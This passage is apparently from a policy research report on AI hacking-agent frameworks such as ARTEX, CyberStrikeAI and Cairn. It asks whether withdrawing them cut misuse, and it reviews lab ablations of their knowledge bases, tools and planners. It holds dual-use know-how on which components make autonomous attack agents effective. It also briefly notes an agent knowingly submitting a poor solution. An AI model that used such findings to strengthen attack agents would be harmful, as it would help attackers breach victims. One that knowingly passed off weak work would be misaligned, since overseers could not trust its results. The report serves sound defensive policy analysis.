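ThreatBook announced on 26 November that it was ending the open-source version immediately and had permanently removed it from GitHub and similar sites. It said attackers around the world were using such tools, including CyberStrikeAI, to attack faster and on a larger scale than before. ThreatBook still offers a closed edition with more features, but to "verified enterprises only".

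The company also told users who came across forks to "question their safety and reliability". The tampered copy of ARTEX shows that this is sound advice, but ThreatBook also has a commercial interest in giving it, since a free fork competes with the product it now sells.

Independent forks were still online four days later. Nobody has measured the effect of the withdrawal on use, and it is too early to measure it well. Intezer's scans end on 24 November, two days before the announcement. If ThreatBook's developers improve the closed edition over time while the forks stay the same, attackers will have a reason to steal it, and vetting will matter more than it did for a free tool with the same features. The next section describes a laboratory test in which researchers removed CyberStrikeAI's tools and measured how much worse it performed, which helps indicate how useful an incomplete copy would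 be.

### Cairn and other rivals

An attacker who could not find or did not trust a copy of ARTEX could use other frameworks. Cairn, another open-source tool from China, is the most prominent in attack reports. Sabin reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks attributed 25 operations against at least 19 organisations to Chinese-speaking hackers who used Cairn in August and September. Google also found Cairn in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector.

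Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) describes a larger campaign, in which a single hacker allegedly used AI agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies. Researchers put the cost of the campaign at about $5,000, or about $50 per company. Peng and colleagues estimate that a thorough professional test of one system costs at least $2,500, though some of that difference is to be expected because a tester has to look for every weakness and an attacker needs only one. At these prices, a few hours spent finding or adapting another framework would add little to the cost of a large campaign.

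Most of this happened while ARTEX was still free and public, so it cannot show that people moved to Cairn because of the withdrawal. It does show that Cairn already worked for real attackers by the time they might have needed it. Censys also found at least 70 machines running both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, and others running ARTEX alongside PentAGI, HexStrike AI or RedAmon. If the operators of these machines lost one framework, they would already have another installed.

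Government agencies have begun to warn about these frameworks as a group. In late November the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies named ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness together. The Italian agency's incident team said that such tools let attackers with little organisation achieve the effectiveness and scale that used to depend on skilled human operators. The Swiss agency reported that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. On 1 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on the same class of tools. Otto, in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026), groups the CISA guidance with alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany that describe familiar kinds of attack happening faster.

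In its second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), dated 5 December, the FBI describes ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. (A presidential order requires US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The notice gives no count of incidents, and CISA has said only that it has responded to "numerous" ones (quoted in Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). These warnings support the claim that attackers have many tools to choose from, but provide little evidence of how much each tool contributes.

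### Were the withdrawals too late?

The withdrawal did little to hinder attackers who were already using ARTEX, because they had the complete code on their own servers and Autumn-27 could not cut them off as the provider of a hosted service could. It also did little to hinder people who heard about ARTEX in October or November and knew how to search GitHub. For both groups, the share of attempts made with a substitute (s in the previous section's formula) was probably close to 100% within a day, and the substitute was nearly identical to the original.

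The remaining argument for the withdrawal is that it may have deterred some people. Newcomers who looked for ARTEX after 8 October found a missing page, unfamiliar copies and, from November, news of a backdoor, and some may have given up. The FBI says that ARTEX allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations. These people are the least able to check a copy for hidden code, and such obstacles should also deter them the most.

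Intezer's figures limit how large this effect can have been. If many newcomers gave up, even more people must have wanted to install ARTEX than the thousands who did. That is possible, given the publicity, but the figures are just as compatible with hardly anybody giving up. The translation also got ten times as many stars as the original, which makes it hard to believe that people had trouble finding a copy. To settle the matter, researchers would have to survey would-be users or compare the tool's spread with that of a rival whose developer did not withdraw it.

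The loss of trust is better documented than deterrence, but it affects legitimate testers as well as criminals. A criminal who runs a backdoored copy may lose stolen data or control of the attack to somebody else, which doesn't help the original victim and could put the data in more hands. A consultant who installs a tampered framework gives an outsider a way into the client's network. Autumn-27's withdrawal left legitimate testers without an official version, and ThreatBook offers its closed edition only to enterprises that pass its checks, so students and independent testers have to use a fork or a rival framework.

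Forking also creates work for defenders. Many security teams block tools by listing their file names and addresses, and The Hacker News notes that these lists go out of date as new forks appear. ReversingLabs found agents that changed their apparent identity with each burst of activity and replaced blocked addresses within minutes. The forks would probably have multiplied even without the withdrawal, since the licence allowed them from the first day, but users have less reason to move to different forks when a single project is maintained.

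Ending work on the open version may also have had a benefit that no scan can detect, because Autumn-27 stopped giving attackers improvements. The developer had maintained popular scanning software and knew the code better than anyone, so another year of that work might have made ARTEX considerably more dangerous than the October version. The size of the benefit depends on whether the people developing the forks are equally good, and two months is too short a time to find out.

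### If the frameworks had stayed private

If Autumn-27 had never published ARTEX, there would have been no copies to fork, short of a leak, and the attacker in South Korea could not have used it in August. But CrowdStrike found that this attacker was also running Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Grok. With those two systems, the attacker could quite possibly have carried out a slower version of the same attack on the banks.

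ARTEX's origins suggest that building a substitute took only modest effort. Its documentation cites Cairn, a public rival, as a design reference, and one experienced developer built it on a code library that the same account had published earlier. Others with similar skills could have done the same, and the 11 fork families show that plenty of people were willing to work on such a tool.

However, attackers and testers could already use Cairn and PentAGI before June, and ARTEX still overtook every comparable framework by a wide margin, by Intezer's count. The totals for Cairn and PentAGI are too low, because both were online before the scans began. Such a large number of people probably wouldn't have chosen ARTEX if it offered nothing extra. It may have been easier to set up, worked better or simply received more press. If its ease of use attracted people who couldn't have managed with a rival,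 keeping ARTEX private would have prevented their attacks.

How many attacks would have been prevented by never releasing ARTEX depends on what the attackers who used it would have done instead. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of them would have used a rival that succeeded 90% as often, and the other 20% would have done nothing. Never releasing ARTEX would then have prevented 28% of their successful attacks. If 95% would have switched to an equally good rival, the reduction would have been only 5%. Nobody has the data to say which case is closer to the truth. The skilled groups in the FBI's and Microsoft's reports would probably have switched, and they also do a large share of the damage.

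Keeping ARTEX private would also have delayed attackers. It was withdrawn after at least seven weeks of misuse, during which attackers learned to use it and made copies. Had it stayed private, they would not have had those weeks with it, and later attackers would have had to use whatever the developers of Cairn or PentAGI had published by then. Because several frameworks were already public, the delay might have been no longer than a competent person needs to learn a different tool.

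If ThreatBook had closed CyberStrikeAI on the day of the purchase in September, two months earlier than it did, attackers would not have received any updates from those two months. Some people who first heard of CyberStrikeAI in the autumn would have found only forks. But most of the 1,300 forks recorded by 10 October were made under the previous owner or within days of the sale, so many copies would still have been available.

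Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider the whole field implies that a bigger change would have required several developers to hold back at once. If the developers of Cairn, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX had all offered their frameworks only to vetted testers, a beginner in 2026 would have had much less to download. But they worked separately, some for competing companies, and publishing openly brought them users and recognition. Even if they had all restricted access, a skilled group could have written its own framework around an available model.

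## Removing knowledge bases, tools and planners from hacking agents in the laboratory

Several research groups have run ablations on hacking agents in the laboratory, usually by removing one component at a time and comparing the scores. Nobody has measured how well an incomplete copy of a withdrawn framework works in real attacks.

Peng and colleagues made the widest comparison, which covered 13 frameworks, including CyberStrikeAI seven months before its withdrawal. Every framework ran on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 and attacked the same 22 practice websites. Each website had deliberate flaws and a hidden string, the "flag", which the agent had to find and submit. The security company XBOW had commissioned the websites from professional testers and kept them private until their release, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training.

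The nine easy challenges were worth 2 points each, the nine medium ones 3, and the four hard ones 5. Each framework tried each challenge twice, so the maximum score was 130. The best framework, CTFSOLVER, scored 88, and PentestGPT, one of the oldest, scored 18. More than 15 people with a background in security then spent four months reading over 1,500 logs, and they could often explain why an agent failed.

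### Knowledge bases

Six of the frameworks had a knowledge base that the researchers could remove. The counts of successful runs below follow from the points.

| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Successful runs out of 44, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 and 32 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | 30 and 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 and 28 |
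| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 and 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 and 20 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 and 24 |

Four scores rose and two fell, but most of these changes are too small to mean much. LuaN1aoAgent's seven extra points came from one more success on an easy challenge and one more on a hard one. If a third of the runs at each difficulty level were coin tosses and the rest always turned out the same, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two scores by 8 or 9 points. Only Cruiser's change is clearly larger than that. The other five frameworks together had 137 successes with their knowledge bases and 137 without.

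One reason for the small effect is that the agents seldom looked anything up. LuaN1aoAgent completed a search of its knowledge base in only half of its 44 runs, usually once per run, and Cruiser did so in nine. When an agent searched, the results often didn't fit the target. Cruiser's knowledge base included examples of common passwords, and the agent kept to those patterns at login pages and got no further. Without the examples, it found the right username and password through its own tests. On another challenge, two frameworks retrieved advice about forging login tokens and pursued it before turning to the form fields, where the weakness was.

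CTFSOLVER runs the exploit scripts in its knowledge base against every page it finds, without waiting for the model to request a search. One script matched a challenge built on an old version of the Apache web server, which has a flaw that became public in 2021. CTFSOLVER solved that challenge both times, while the other 14 systems solved it in 6 of 28 runs. Agents rarely failed because they lacked information about the flaw. In 17 of the 30 runs, including CTFSOLVER's, the agent named the right vulnerability but could not produce a working exploit. Without its knowledge base, CTFSOLVER failed this challenge twice, which accounts for its entire four-point loss.

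So a tested exploit for the exact flaw the agent faced made a large difference, while general hacking advice made almost none. A developer who wants to withhold part of a knowledge base would do best to start with the working exploits. In this case, though, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could all exploit the Apache flaw fairly reliably without one. Peng and colleagues still recommend a regularly updated knowledge base to cover flaws newer than the model's training. A later section covers other experiments that vary how much an agent is told about a flaw.

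### Tools and self-written code

CyberStrikeAI came in a full version with 115 tools and a reduced version with 30. The full version scored 58, with 24 successful runs, and the reduced version scored 55, with 23. Removing 85 tools lowered the agent's performance only slightly, mainly because it could write small programs to do the same jobs. In the reduced version, the share of tool calls that ran the agent's own Python code rose from 11% on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones.

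A long list of tools can even hinder an agent. On a challenge that involved planting a script in a web page, the full version never called the tool designed for that purpose. It used general tools for most of its steps and failed both times, while the reduced version succeeded.

Peng and colleagues conclude that code an agent writes itself is a poor replacement for specialised tools on hard targets, because the reduced version solved none of them. They may well be right, but they have little evidence for it. The full version solved one hard challenge in one of eight attempts, and the researchers think the difference in scores is more likely due to chance. CyberStrikeAI also solved that challenge once in the knowledge-base experiment, apparently with only the 30 tools.

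The two baselines are better evidence that attackers can do without a specialised framework. They were general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, which the researchers connected to DeepSeek and gave a short prompt and a terminal. They scored 72 and 69, ahead of nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. They lacked the custom planning, retrieval and tool-handling code that the developers of the other frameworks had written. But they had the standard free security programs that come with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, so this was not a test of hacking without tools.

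Some of that custom code hurt performance. Tinyctfer, a framework built on Claude Code, scored 68, one point less than Claude Code with a short prompt. Tinyctfer made the model write a Python script for each test, while the baseline could send a single command and see the website's reply at once. The extra steps slowed trial and error, and a script could fail for reasons unrelated to the target.

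The ability to write and run code may matter more than any particular tool. *NetAgent* (2026) describes a defensive agent that detects attacks on websites. Replacing its free code-writing with fixed calls to the same library of functions lowered its F1, a score that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, by 26.6 points. Removing the knowledge base lowered it by 5.4 points. But general coding agents can already write and run code, so withholding an attack framework does not take this ability away from their users.

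### Planners

Peng and colleagues compared frameworks with different planners but did not remove a planner from any of them. Frameworks with elaborate planners ranked both high and low. LuaN1aoAgent, which keeps one graph of its tasks and another of its findings, came second overall and did best on the hard challenges, with 15 of 40 points. VulnBot, which also plans with a graph, and PentestGPT, which plans with a tree, came last. H-Pentest had three planners, and their conflicting suggestions confused the part of the agent that had to act on them. Three frameworks that worked as a single agent with no separate planner were among the top six. Because the frameworks differ in many other ways, the ranking can't show how much a planner contributes by itself.

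Wang, Shi and colleagues tested planning more directly in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025). They had noticed that Claude Code often abandoned an approach halfway, repeated work and jumped between ideas. Their system, CheckMate, moves planning from the language model to a classical planner, an older kind of program that uses explicit rules.

Each action in the planner's library has effects and conditions that must be met before it can start. For example, the agent can look up flaws in a certain program only after an earlier action has identified that program on the target. At each step the planner lists the actions whose conditions are met, and the model picks one and carries it out. The model then translates the output into simple facts, which the planner adds to its record of the target. The planner keeps track of the available actions and the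 agent's progress, so the agent can't lose track of either.

On 120 practice systems, CheckMate gained interactive access to 88%, and its success rate was over 20% better than that of Claude Code, the best existing system in the test. On 20 targets that both could break into, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took under eight minutes, less than half of what Claude Code needed. Across three runs of each task, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on 75% of the tasks.

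Wang and colleagues then compared the planner with two other ways to improve Claude Code. One let it retrieve from a database of more than 14,000 specialised tool modules and templates. The other made it keep a structured planning file and update it after every command. Both made the agent more efficient, but the classical planner helped more. But all four methods, including plain Claude Code, broke in at least once in this test of 20 tasks. The comparison therefore measures how much time and money the planner saves and how much more consistent it makes the agent, but gives little evidence about whether it makes new attacks possible. It also mixes two components, since CheckMate's library of ready-made actions is a kind of knowledge base.

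A smaller experiment shows the same pattern more clearly. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built three versions of one agent and ran each three times on 30 XBOW challenges with GPT-5. The simplest version had only an executor, which chooses and carries out actions. The next added an evaluator that checks each action beforehand, and the most complex also had a planner.

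| Version | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs out of 90 | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor only | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 |

Without the planner and the evaluator, an attacker with one attempt per target would break into 15% fewer targets. An attacker with three attempts per target would break into as many as before, but each attempt would cost about 30 cents more. Because a failed attempt may alert the victim, a planner probably helps more against a well-monitored company than against thousands of unmonitored websites.

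### When a planner did make new attacks possible

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, obtained a stronger result for planning. They first examined 200 failed attempts by five existing frameworks. In 42% of them, the agent had a sensible idea but lacked a tool or the knowledge to carry it out. In the other 58%, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but still failed. Some agents forgot a password they had found earlier, some committed to one route too soon, and others kept gathering information without acting on it.

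The researchers attribute these navigation failures to the agents having no running estimate of how hard a route was. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, estimates difficulty from the number of steps that seem to remain, the strength of the evidence so far, past attempts on that route and the amount of text the model is already handling. It gathers more information when a route looks hard, attacks when it looks easy and drops routes that keep failing.

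The tests of PentestGPT v2 started with a bare agent and added one component at a time, with GPT-5.2 as the model. They covered 104 XBOW web challenges, 13 single machines and a simulated company network of five computers.

| Version | Web challenges solved | Machines fully controlled | Network computers compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Tools and documentation added | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
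| Planner added | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

Tools helped most with the web challenges and not at all on the network, where the agent needed the planner and the memory to get further. Each row of the table adds one component to those already present, so the table doesn't show how the agent would do with a planner and memory but no special tools.

### Why the results differ

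Task length explains part of the disagreement. According to Deng and colleagues, an XBOW challenge typically takes one to three steps, and better tools would fix 68% of the failures. The company network takes five to ten steps across several computers, and 79% of the failures remain whatever tools the agent has. This fits the scores in Peng and colleagues' study, where the two general coding agents did well on easy and medium challenges but each scored only 5 of 40 points on the hard ones.

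Tools added 14 percentage points in one study and made hardly any difference in the other, although both used XBOW challenges. The two experiments changed different things. Deng and colleagues gave a bare agent 38 tools with documentation and checks on each command, whereas Peng and colleagues cut a long list to 30 tools, and those 30 may have covered most of what the agent needed.

Good tools may also help GPT-5.2 agents more than DeepSeek agents. GPT-5.2 tended to write its own scripts when it had few specialised tools, and it often quit early. In Peng and colleagues' tests, it scored 55 in XBow-Competition and 74 in CTFSOLVER, which supplies more of these tools.

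Changing the model had more effect than removing any component. These are the scores of two frameworks with five models:

| Model | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 77 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 68 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 |

The best and worst models differed by 44 points in one framework and 32 in the other, while removing a knowledge base made a difference of at most 15 points. Model choice also mattered in Bouchari and colleagues' simplest agent, which solved 9 challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5.

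The model also affects which components matter. XBow-Competition includes a helper agent that the main agent never called while it ran on DeepSeek, so removing the helper would have had no effect. With Opus 4.6, the main agent handed difficult subtasks to the helper and solved a hard challenge that way. On another challenge, which required the agent to combine two flaws, only 5 of 30 runs on DeepSeek succeeded. Some of those successes came from frameworks that kept an explicit record of their findings. Three frameworks without such a record failed on DeepSeek but succeeded reliably with Opus 4.6, so the better model made up for the missing memory component.

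If that holds generally, withholding a planner or memory system will matter less as models improve. Deng and colleagues think it holds for many existing designs, which they describe as workarounds for the weaknesses of 2023 models. The five frameworks they compared solved between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the gap between best and worst narrowed only from 12 percentage points to 9. They expect planners that estimate difficulty, like the one in PentestGPT v2, to keep their value. With a newer model, PentestGPT v2 scored 85% and its best rival 61%.

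That lead calls for some caution, because Deng and colleagues built the winning system and ran the others with default settings. Wang and colleagues also tested their own planner. Developers know how to get the best out of their own software, which could affect the results even if neither group did anything unfair. Peng and colleagues had less at stake because they compared frameworks that other people had written.

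### Why an ablation can mislead in both directions

The effect of removing a component depends on which other components the agent keeps. In the *NetAgent* experiments, removing the knowledge base lowered performance by 5.4 points when the agent still had tools that classify web traffic, and by 68.9 points when it did not.

*APT-Agent* (2026) gives an example of two components that could not substitute for each other. The complete agent succeeded in 59 of 70 attempts, compared with 50 without a module that corrects faulty commands, 46 without one that prevents redundant actions, and 38 without either. Removing both lost 21 successes, nearly the sum of the separate losses of 9 and 13. These results come from one design, however. Wang and colleagues observed that Claude Code is good at correcting its own failed commands, so an attacker who lacked the correction module could switch to a general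 coding agent instead of running the incomplete one.

Wang and colleagues also replaced each half of their strongest existing system. They ran Claude Code with OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini, and they ran the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a different agent program. Neither combination got as far as confirming a usable flaw on any target. Claude Code may still be capable of harm without an Anthropic model, since it scored 69 in Peng and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. The targets were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the most likely explanation is that o4-mini was a poor substitute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while DeepSeek was a decent one.

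An ablation can exaggerate the benefit of withholding a component, but it can also understate the importance of the component's contents. When Peng and colleagues deleted a knowledge base, the same information remained in the model's training data and in public databases. Their result shows that withholding one framework's copy achieves little, but it leaves open whether attackers would manage equally well if the information were available nowhere.

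Practice targets add another uncertainty. They always contain an exploitable flaw and usually have no one defending them. He and colleagues conclude that such challenges tend to overstate what agents can do in the real world. Their survey includes a 2025 benchmark, PACEbench, on which every agent scored zero when a web application firewall protected the target. Scores can also understate an agent's ability. One framework in Peng and colleagues' study completed the difficult part of a break-in, then mistook its own test message for the flag and stopped, an error that would not have affected a criminal seeking a customer database.

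The samples are also small. Peng and colleagues ran each challenge only twice and used a single model for their knowledge-base and tool experiments, while attackers in autumn 2026 had newer models. More repetitions would show whether a seven-point change is real, but not how soon someone could replace the missing component.

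## Rebuilding a planner and search tool that a company keeps private

An outsider who lacks a component can try to build one. In early February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web in many steps and answers questions from what it finds. Customers could use the product, but OpenAI disclosed little about the agent framework that planned the searches and ran the tools.

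### Open Deep Research

Staff at the hosting site Hugging Face gave themselves 24 hours to reproduce and publish the framework. Their *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) appeared on 4 February, the day after OpenAI's release. They tested their copy on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of searching and reasoning. One asks which fruits in a certain painting were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949, and identifies the liner only as a prop in a later film.

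| System | Score on GAIA's validation questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without an agent framework | under 7% |
| Hugging Face's agent, with actions written as structured requests | 33% |
| Magentic-One, the best earlier open framework | about 46% |
| Hugging Face's agent, with actions written as code | 55.15% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 67.36% |

Deep Research was about 21 points ahead of the best open framework on GAIA when it came out, and the Hugging Face team closed 9 of those points in roughly a day. The validation set has 165 questions, so the remaining 12 points are about 20 questions, which is too many to attribute to luck. Deep Research's lead over all earlier systems was smaller than its lead over open frameworks, because *Agents Go Deep* gives the previous best GAIA score by any system as 63.64%.

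The team worked quickly because it already had most of the parts. It used its own agent library, smolagents, and took a text-only web browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, a Microsoft project, with few changes. The model was o1, which OpenAI sold to developers. The largest improvement came from a technique that other researchers had published the year before, in which the model writes each action as a short program instead of a structured request that names one tool. A program can run several searches at once and store the results. Without this technique, the same agent scored 22 points lower, a larger gap than the one between the full agent and OpenAI's product.

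Specialists who already knew the benchmark needed 24 hours to assemble the public parts. A beginner would have taken much longer, but after 4 February a beginner could download the result. In comments under the announcement, however, several people reported that the public demonstration failed after long waits because the agent had collected more text than its model could accept. Others could not get the code to run on their own computers.

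An ablation can greatly overstate the effect of withholding a component. GAIA questions are harmless, but if success on them stood for success at some kind of misuse, comparing Deep Research with GPT-4 alone would suggest that withholding the framework prevents about 90% of that misuse. If everyone used Hugging Face's copy instead, the reduction would be 18%, and some of that would not be due to the framework.

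### What the copy lacked

Deep Research ran on o3, a newer OpenAI model than the o1 that Hugging Face's team used. A news report quoted in the discussion thread *Open Deep Research* (2025) called o3 the "crucial component" that all the reproductions lacked. Hugging Face's team also did no training of its own. The team itself named its browser as a weakness because it could read only text, while OpenAI had recently built one that could operate web pages much as a person does.

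Nobody has separated the effects of the model, the training and the browser. That would require running o3 in Hugging Face's framework and o1 in OpenAI's, and outsiders could do neither in February 2025. But OpenAI had the advantage in all three, so the private planning code probably accounts for only part of the 12-point gap, and possibly none of it.

Open developers have since trained models for this work too. By October 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba had released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained to search and reason over many steps. McConnon, in *Deep research on a dime*, reports that it topped Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models, and that its developers consider it faster and cheaper than other agents capable of complex research. They also report better results than proprietary agents on several benchmarks. Outsiders therefore took a day to produce a usable framework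 and about eight months to produce an open model trained to work with one.

Hugging Face's framework, Open Deep Research, is still used as a research baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in different frameworks and records both accuracy and cost. On GAIA, some models did better in Open Deep Research than in the leaderboard's general-purpose framework, while others became less accurate, more expensive or both. The general-purpose framework is also built on smolagents, so these results compare two open designs and don't give an updated figure for the gap with OpenAI's product. A single score for an open framework can mislead because it depends on which model is connected to the framework.

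### Training a model for its own framework

A company that owns both the model and the framework has an advantage that outsiders can't copy in a day. It can train the model inside the framework, so that the model learns to use those particular tools, and then adjust the framework to suit how the model behaves. Gundlach and colleagues think this may happen with Claude models and Claude Code. If the effect is large, outsiders who connect the same model to their own framework will get worse results, and a stolen framework will be less useful without its model.

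METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this fairly directly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It normally uses two frameworks of its own, neither of which is tuned to a particular company's models. One is a simple ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, consults an adviser before every step, generates several possible actions and carries out the highest-rated one.

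METR used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare Claude Code with its own ReAct loop, and GPT-5 to compare Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its own Triframe framework. To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons. Two equally good frameworks would each come out ahead in about half of the samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second comparison favoured Triframe.

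In the transcripts, GPT-5 running in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are designed for people who check in as the agent works, but METR's tasks involve no people. An attacker who wants an agent to run unattended may therefore gain little from a polished commercial framework.

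To check whether the commercial frameworks needed a larger budget, METR raised Claude Code's from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and the time horizon barely changed. A more serious gap is that METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for use in Codex, which should benefit most from joint training. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex in Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a considerable advantage, so the experiment does not rule out the counter-argument for specially trained models. However, in preliminary experiments for an earlier report on a model of this type, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had found no major improvement from Codex over METR's own frameworks. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, but with a range from 75 minutes to nearly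 six hours.

Some users disagree with METR's result. A participant in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a consensus that GPT models work better in Codex than elsewhere. That could hold for everyday programming with a person present but not for METR's tasks.

Gundlach and colleagues' data give the counter-argument more support. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published research. In the most extreme cases, changing the framework could make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. The researchers equate this with two years of progress, because the price of a fixed level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. After adjusting for price and for differences between benchmarks, they found that the choice of framework explained more of the variation in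 scores than the choice of model.

This seems to contradict both METR's finding and the laboratory tests of hacking agents, in which changing the model mattered more than removing any component, but the studies measure different things. Better models often cost more, so an analysis that adjusts for price also removes some of the benefit of a better model. Many of the frameworks in the data were designed for one benchmark and may not work as well on anything else. Most of the large differences were between a specialised framework and one particular general-purpose framework, both available to outsiders. These differences show that a poor framework can waste a lot of money, but not whether outsiders can build a good one.

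The most direct tests of the counter-argument keep the model fixed and replace its maker's framework with someone else's. METR found no reliable loss in performance in either of its two cases, but Wang and colleagues found a severe loss when they moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of Claude Code. An outsider who tries only one framework may therefore do badly. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that trying several and keeping the best helps, since Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

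Even where joint training works, it protects the company only while the trained model is unavailable. Once the company sells access to that model, customers can run it in the company's own product or try it in any other framework. In February 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was the part that outsiders could not obtain by working for another week.

### Improving a framework with a small budget

A home-made substitute can also improve after its builder starts using it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone could improve a hacking agent with a small amount of computing power and no outside help. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and initially solved an average of 58% of 36 practice tasks from a hacking contest for high school students. With eight hours on one high-end processor, for less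 than $36, the researchers raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that starting rate, which implies a success rate above 81%.

Part of that gain came from extra attempts. The 58% is the success rate on a single try, whereas the best results came from letting the agent retry a task and revise its own instructions after each failure. Repeated tries are realistic if an attacker has a copy of the target software and can restart at will, but much less so against a company that locks an account after a few wrong passwords. Improvements made before the attack, which would help even on a single try, required more computing and produced smaller gains for the same money.

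One of those improvements is directly relevant to withheld planners. Wei and colleagues had the model rewrite its own workflow, the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools, and test each version on a separate set of practice tasks. Some versions beat the original, which people had designed, though many were worse than the ones before them. Withholding a planner is meant to make this kind of design work hard to obtain, yet a 2024 model that anyone can download did some of it. Current models are far better at programming, and Gundlach and colleagues expect that competition to improve frameworks, perhaps with AI designing them, could itself become a source of progress. They think it is possible, but less likely, that strong models will make tools as they go and need no elaborate framework.

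Spending more on each run can also partly make up for a weaker design. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents solved steadily more of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark as the spending limit for each challenge rose. On defensive investigations, however, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. An attacker with an inferior planner may therefore be able to recover some of the lost performance by paying for longer runs, which a criminal group can afford more easily than a student.

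All this affects p₂, the success rate with a substitute, in the formula for remaining misuse. That rate will probably rise after somebody publishes the substitute, so a developer who relies on a test from the day of publication will overestimate how much misuse the withholding prevents in later months.

### When the search tool is a hosted service

A planner consists of code, so one person can write a new one. A web search engine depends on a huge, constantly updated index that few companies can afford to maintain. Agent developers therefore usually rent a search tool from a supplier, who can switch it off.

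Microsoft withdrew a hosted component on 11 August 2025, when it retired its Bing Search APIs, which let other companies' programs send queries to Bing and receive lists of results. It directed customers to a search feature within its Azure platform for building agents. Microsoft did not present the change as a measure against misuse. Unlike ARTEX's users, who kept the code, Bing's customers had never had a copy of the index, so programs that relied on the APIs stopped getting results from them.

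A developer who loses access to one search service could switch to another supplier. The online course *Build a deep research agent*, which uses Hugging Face's smolagents, gets its search results from a company called Tavily, and the instructor sets up the connection at the start of the lesson. To switch, the developer has to open a new account and rewrite the small piece of code that sends the queries. The results will differ somewhat, and the new supplier may charge more, but the rest of the agent can stay the same.

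A supplier that withdraws a hosted component cuts off all access to its own version immediately, but the effect on misuse depends on how many rivals it has. If there were only one search company, it could cut off every agent's access to search. With several, an attacker loses access only if all of them refuse service. The companies would struggle to identify attackers, because each sees separate queries about software versions and error messages, many of which ordinary programmers also send.

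Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company could protect its framework against theft by making it depend on tools that only the company or approved organisations can reach, so that a thief would get an incomplete agent. By the same reasoning, this would do little to stop a thief if the missing tool were general web search, but more if it were a private database that no other supplier offered.

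### What evaluators assume about outsiders

People who test models for dangerous abilities have largely stopped treating a missing framework as protection. They try to get the best performance out of a model, which they call "elicitation", and this includes building a good framework around the model. If they test with a poor framework, they may conclude that a model is harmless when a skilled outsider could make it dangerous.

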